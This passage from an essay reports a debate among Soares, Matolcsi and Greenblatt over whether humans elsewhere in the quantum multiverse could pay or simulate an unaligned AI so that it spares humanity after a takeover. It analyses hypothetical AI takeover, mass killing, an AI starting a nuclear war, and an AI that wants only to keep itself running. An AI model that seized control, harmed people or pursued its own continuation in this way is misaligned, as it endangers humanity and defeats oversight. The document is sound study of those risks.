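When people see the AI's factories coming and know that they are about to die, branches that split off from theirs moments earlier contain the same people with the same memories, who would badly want to save them. But almost everyone in those branches dies too. Branches that split off generations ago may contain far more survivors, but these are different people, with an enormous number of lost populations to care about. The most distant candidates are all the species that ever evolved intelligence, some of which might pay to save strangers.

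Soares gave an example of the distant kind. Suppose one branch in a billion contains a much more competent civilization, and nearly all such civilizations survive. If each picks a lost civilization at random and spends a millionth of its resources on it, the average lost branch receives

10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁵

of a universe. This would buy tens of millions of stars, but it's ten million times too little to pay for a year's delay.

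Part of this exchange was a misunderstanding. Soares had written about branches that split at the "last minute", which Matolcsi took to mean 60 seconds, but Soares meant whatever point Matolcsi thought relevant. Soares agreed that, given 50 years, 75 quantum events could very likely save humanity, because they could change who gets born. His best guess was that 75 would not be enough starting from 2024, but he said he hadn't thought about it in detail and was open to argument.

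### Births, illnesses and careers

Matolcsi and Greenblatt tried to supply that argument using Soares's own career. If quantum history had gone slightly differently, his parents would have had a different child instead of him. If all the quantum events in 50 years could change humanity's prospects by only 2⁻⁷⁵, then Soares's birth could not have changed them by more. Matolcsi said that anyone who believed this should give up AI safety and buy malaria bed nets.

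Greenblatt put rough numbers on the point. Suppose that without Soares, the probability of an AI takeover would be one in ten billion higher. His existence depended on something like a single bit of quantum chance about 35 years earlier, so 75 well-chosen bits should be able to improve the odds by at least that much. Ten bits in the last ten years might have given him one more healthy week of work by changing the weather or who caught a cold. If he works for 20 years, that week is worth about

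1/52 × 1/20 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹³

which is still billions of times more than 2⁻⁷⁵.

Soares answered that he could be uncertain whether humanity will survive even if physics has already settled it, and that this uncertainty gives him a reason to work. He also thought that his choices have a point because of the worlds where they make a difference. This reply seems adequate, because Greenblatt's figure is an average over everything Soares thinks possible, and all of it could come from a small chance that humanity is close to the threshold between survival and failure. Soares's claim was about the worlds where humanity fails and isn't close to that threshold. Greenblatt acknowledged that he had averaged over facts about how useful Soares would be, when the question was about the branches themselves.

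The argument also supports Matolcsi's criticism of the number 75 more than it supports his proposal. A success measure of one in ten billion would be far larger than 2⁻⁷⁵, but survivors would still have to pay a hundred times what they own to cover a year's delay. Greenblatt's starting figures are lower limits, so the true measure could be much higher, but nobody in the discussion had a way to estimate it.

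### An insurance pool for civilizations

Greenblatt thought there was a better source of payment than humanity's near relatives. In his simplest example, intelligent life evolves on three planets of equal measure. Each has an independent 50% chance of losing control to an AI, and the inhabitants would give up to a thousandth of their future resources to avoid dying. They agree that any planet that keeps control will pay the AIs on the others to spare their makers. All three populations then survive unless every planet fails, so each one's chance rises from 1/2 to

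1 − (1/2)³ = 7/8

Soares replied that the better-prepared planets would think harder about their own chances before joining the pool. He compared humanity to a lifelong smoker who tries to buy cancer insurance with a visible tumor in his throat. Others might give him money out of kindness, but they wouldn't share a policy with him. Greenblatt saw this as another case of the digit-of-π version of counterfactual mugging. At ten, before he started smoking, the smoker would have wanted to join the pool, and an updateless agent keeps to the deal it would have wanted then.

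Soares rejected the idea that good decision theory means acting on commitments one would have made in ignorance. He said he would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker because he can see that not paying leads to dying in the desert. He compared an insurance deal that works only if nobody thinks about their own competence to a contract that becomes void if the customer reads the fine print. He thought competent civilizations would be right to distrust such a deal and could find better ways to insure themselves.

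Greenblatt then suggested a pool made up only of civilizations that looked about as competent as ours. He understood Soares to put the chance of a takeover at about 85%, which meant that Earth had a real chance of being among the payers. Even in the worst tenth of cases, Greenblatt expected more than one in a thousand of these civilizations to keep control. If sparing each of the others costs a hundred-millionth of a universe, the survivors would have to pay about a hundred-thousandth of what they own. People willing to give a thousandth could cover this a hundred times over.

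Whether the pool works then depends on how closely its members' failures are correlated. Soares thought there was a decent chance that the problem is too hard for any civilization like Earth, in which case a pool of similar members would fail almost everywhere at once. More competent members would make the pool safer but would have less reason to let Earth in. Greenblatt's answer to the difficulty of getting in requires civilizations to honor a deal they would have made before learning how competent they were. His answer to the difficulty of correlated failures is an estimate of measure, which he said he hadn't thought about very carefully.

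Both of them thought the pool could help but might fail. Greenblatt guessed that insurance schemes had about a 35% chance of mattering given his own view of the risk, and 20% given Soares's, unless simple kindness had already achieved most of what the schemes could. Matolcsi wrote that if he were starting again, he would put more emphasis on insurance among young civilizations that don't yet know their chances.

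### Do the simulations add anything?

Soares had always maintained that the simulations in Matolcsi's plan contributed nothing to the payment. Suppose humans survive in one branch in a billion and simulate the AI a trillion times in each. There are then

10⁻⁹ × 10¹² = 1,000

simulated AIs, weighted by branch, for every real one. An AI that counted copies would conclude that it was almost certainly simulated, for much the same reason as Yudkowsky's lottery player expects to win. But an AI that wants paperclips compares the total number it gets by taking the universe in front of it with the total it gets by cooperating. The survivors have only a billionth of the measure to pay with, however many simulations they run.

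Greenblatt agreed that accurate prediction would work as well as simulation for an AI with a sensible decision theory. Matolcsi largely accepted this too, but wanted to keep the simulations in case the first AI to take over was less sensible. An AI that follows causal decision theory won't act to earn a payment in another branch, because its actions can't cause one. It may still behave well if it thinks it's being tested and will be paid afterwards. Running a million simulations and paying ten planets in each takes few more resources than running one and paying ten million planets, so Matolcsi saw no reason not to spread the payment out.

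Greenblatt warned that if an AI can be swayed by the number of simulations, others besides humans will take advantage of it, and may get everything it owns before humans benefit. A commenter added that an AI that has already won could simulate its own early stages and reward ruthlessness. Matolcsi answered that the simulations take relatively few resources, but the AI would also have to offer more than humans do. An AI that values every planet equally wouldn't give up more than one planet to gain one.

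### Rival bidders

Surviving humans might have enough to pay the AI and still be outbid. Soares imagined an AI in another doomed branch that is willing to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the first AI turns one planet into staples. If that AI's branch has more measure than the surviving humans' branches, its offer could easily be worth more than theirs.

But like A and B with their orchards and meadows, AIs that value all planets equally and agree about measure gain nothing by swapping planets. The AI that wants staples would need a special reason to give two planets for one, such as caring about something in particular in the other branch. Matolcsi thinks humans are unusual in having such a reason. He would give a whole galaxy in a branch where humans win to keep Earth in a branch where they lose. Few other bidders would care about Earth, since someone who wanted it only for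 its matter could trade for a different planet.

Soares also considered rival buyers in the AI's own branch. The AI might scan human brains before killing everyone and keep the scans in case it later met aliens who wanted them. These aliens would have an advantage over buyers in other branches, because the AI wouldn't have to discount their payment in stars for low measure. Some might be kind, but others might want human minds for purposes that humans would hate. Greenblatt noted that scans can be copied, so selling a scan to one of the others wouldn't prevent a kind buyer from getting a copy.

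### What Soares conceded

Soares also argued that distant survivors would waste most of their payments on civilizations that never existed. He compared their task to working out where every molecule is in a box of gas that was once squeezed into one corner. Many arrangements would look right today, but almost none would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Similarly, survivors could imagine plausible doomed civilizations without finding the ones that have appreciable squared amplitude. If 50 bits of uncertainty remained, the payment to each real civilization would shrink by a factor of 2⁵⁰. For survivors who are one in a billion, or about 2⁻³⁰, the combined factor is 2⁻⁸⁰, which is too little to buy a star.

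Matolcsi answered that the AI has the same problem. It doesn't know which histories are physically likely either, so it can't recognize its own world as one of the real ones. If evolved life aligns its AI in half of all branches, and each success leads to two simulated takeovers, there are two simulated takeovers for every real one, and a young AI should give itself a 2/3 chance of being simulated. Learning the strength of gravity or the name of its maker doesn't change this, because those details are as surprising in a real world as in a simulated one. The commenter dxu objected that a simulated world takes a longer program to specify than a real one, since the program has to locate the simulation inside a larger universe. Matolcsi replied that a program also has to locate the AI on the real Earth.

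The two men could not agree, so they proposed to bet $100 on the verdict of judges they both trusted. Soares changed his mind while they were settling the terms in private, so they never needed the judges. He said publicly that his argument about wasted payments was "straightforwardly incorrect". If AIs can't tell simulations from reality, they control more of the quantum multiverse overall by accepting such trades, even if the simulators never reproduce any real AI exactly. Simulators could also wait until a nearby species was about to launch a dangerous AI and use that as their test case.

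This removed one reason for thinking the payment would be tiny. It didn't give the survivors any more measure, and Soares did not withdraw his view that failures are correlated across branches. He still thought the whole scheme amounted to a sale to local aliens. The simulators in the last example could drop the pretense, buy the AI's makers from it for one star, and give the makers a second star to live on. The humans' fate would then depend on what the buyers want, so he expected their future to be "weird rather than nice", though he granted that a meaningful share of buyers might be honoring a bargain instead of following a whim.

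Matolcsi welcomed the concession but still wanted humans to run some simulations of their own. An AI might eventually find no friendly aliens within reach, but evidence that civilizations run such tests could still give it a reason to spare people.

### Would the survivors want to pay?

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone knew the exact measure of every branch. Soares suggested in 2022 that one large universe is more than twice as good as two small ones, because people have more fun together, so survivors might prefer to keep their planets. A commenter called this "astronomically wrong" and preferred a guaranteed utopia of 100 million people, including loved ones, to a 1% chance of anything at all and a 99% chance of extinction.

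Matolcsi was more annoyed than puzzled by the reluctance to pay. Soares and Yudkowsky often warn people that AI will probably kill their children. If they wouldn't spend a billionth of humanity's future resources to prevent that, he wrote, they should admit that they care mainly about the size of the future. One reply was that a hundred-millionth seems trivial to people today partly because extra money soon stops being useful to them, but giving it up would be a real sacrifice for future utilitarians who can turn every star into happy lives.

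Others asked why survivors should pay an AI when they could simulate the lost people themselves and give them a good life. Soares thought distant members of an insurance pool might well prefer this, since it avoids the cost of the trade. If survivors value one more happy copy of a person as much as the original's survival, the simulation is the better choice. Matolcsi, however, wants the original Earth to continue. He admits that this preference may be incoherent, but he expects enough people to share it.

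The AI's character matters just as much. It may not take simulations or distant payments seriously, which Matolcsi considers one of the more serious ways his plan could fail. Greenblatt pointed out that the AI would give up the most by sparing people during the takeover and just after it, when it may not yet be able to predict what anyone in another branch will do. If it's racing against human armies or a rival AI, it might start a nuclear war and accept a smaller reward. An AI that wanted only to keep itself running would be easy to persuade with a reward, because it has little use for another planet.

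### Later replies

In a comment on *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Greenblatt agreed that decision theory won't get humans a large share of the universe from an unaligned AI. But he thought Soares had failed to rule out a share between a millionth and a trillionth, which could be enough to keep people alive. He added that an AI willing to give up that much might still kill hundreds of millions of people while taking over.

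He returned to the subject in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which concludes that a takeover would kill a large fraction of humanity but probably not everyone. He called the notes low-effort and very speculative, and set aside the possibility that we are in a simulation as a "huge complication". He also doubted that estimates of the death toll should change what most people do, since someone who came to expect an AI takeover to kill 25% of people instead of 90% would still have about as much reason to prevent one.

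A commenter on Matolcsi's post gave a further reason for this in 2024. Any payment has to come from branches where humans kept control, so the bargain multiplies the value of success but can't substitute for it. If humans double the measure of the branches where they succeed, they also double what those branches can offer in exchange for Earth in all the others.
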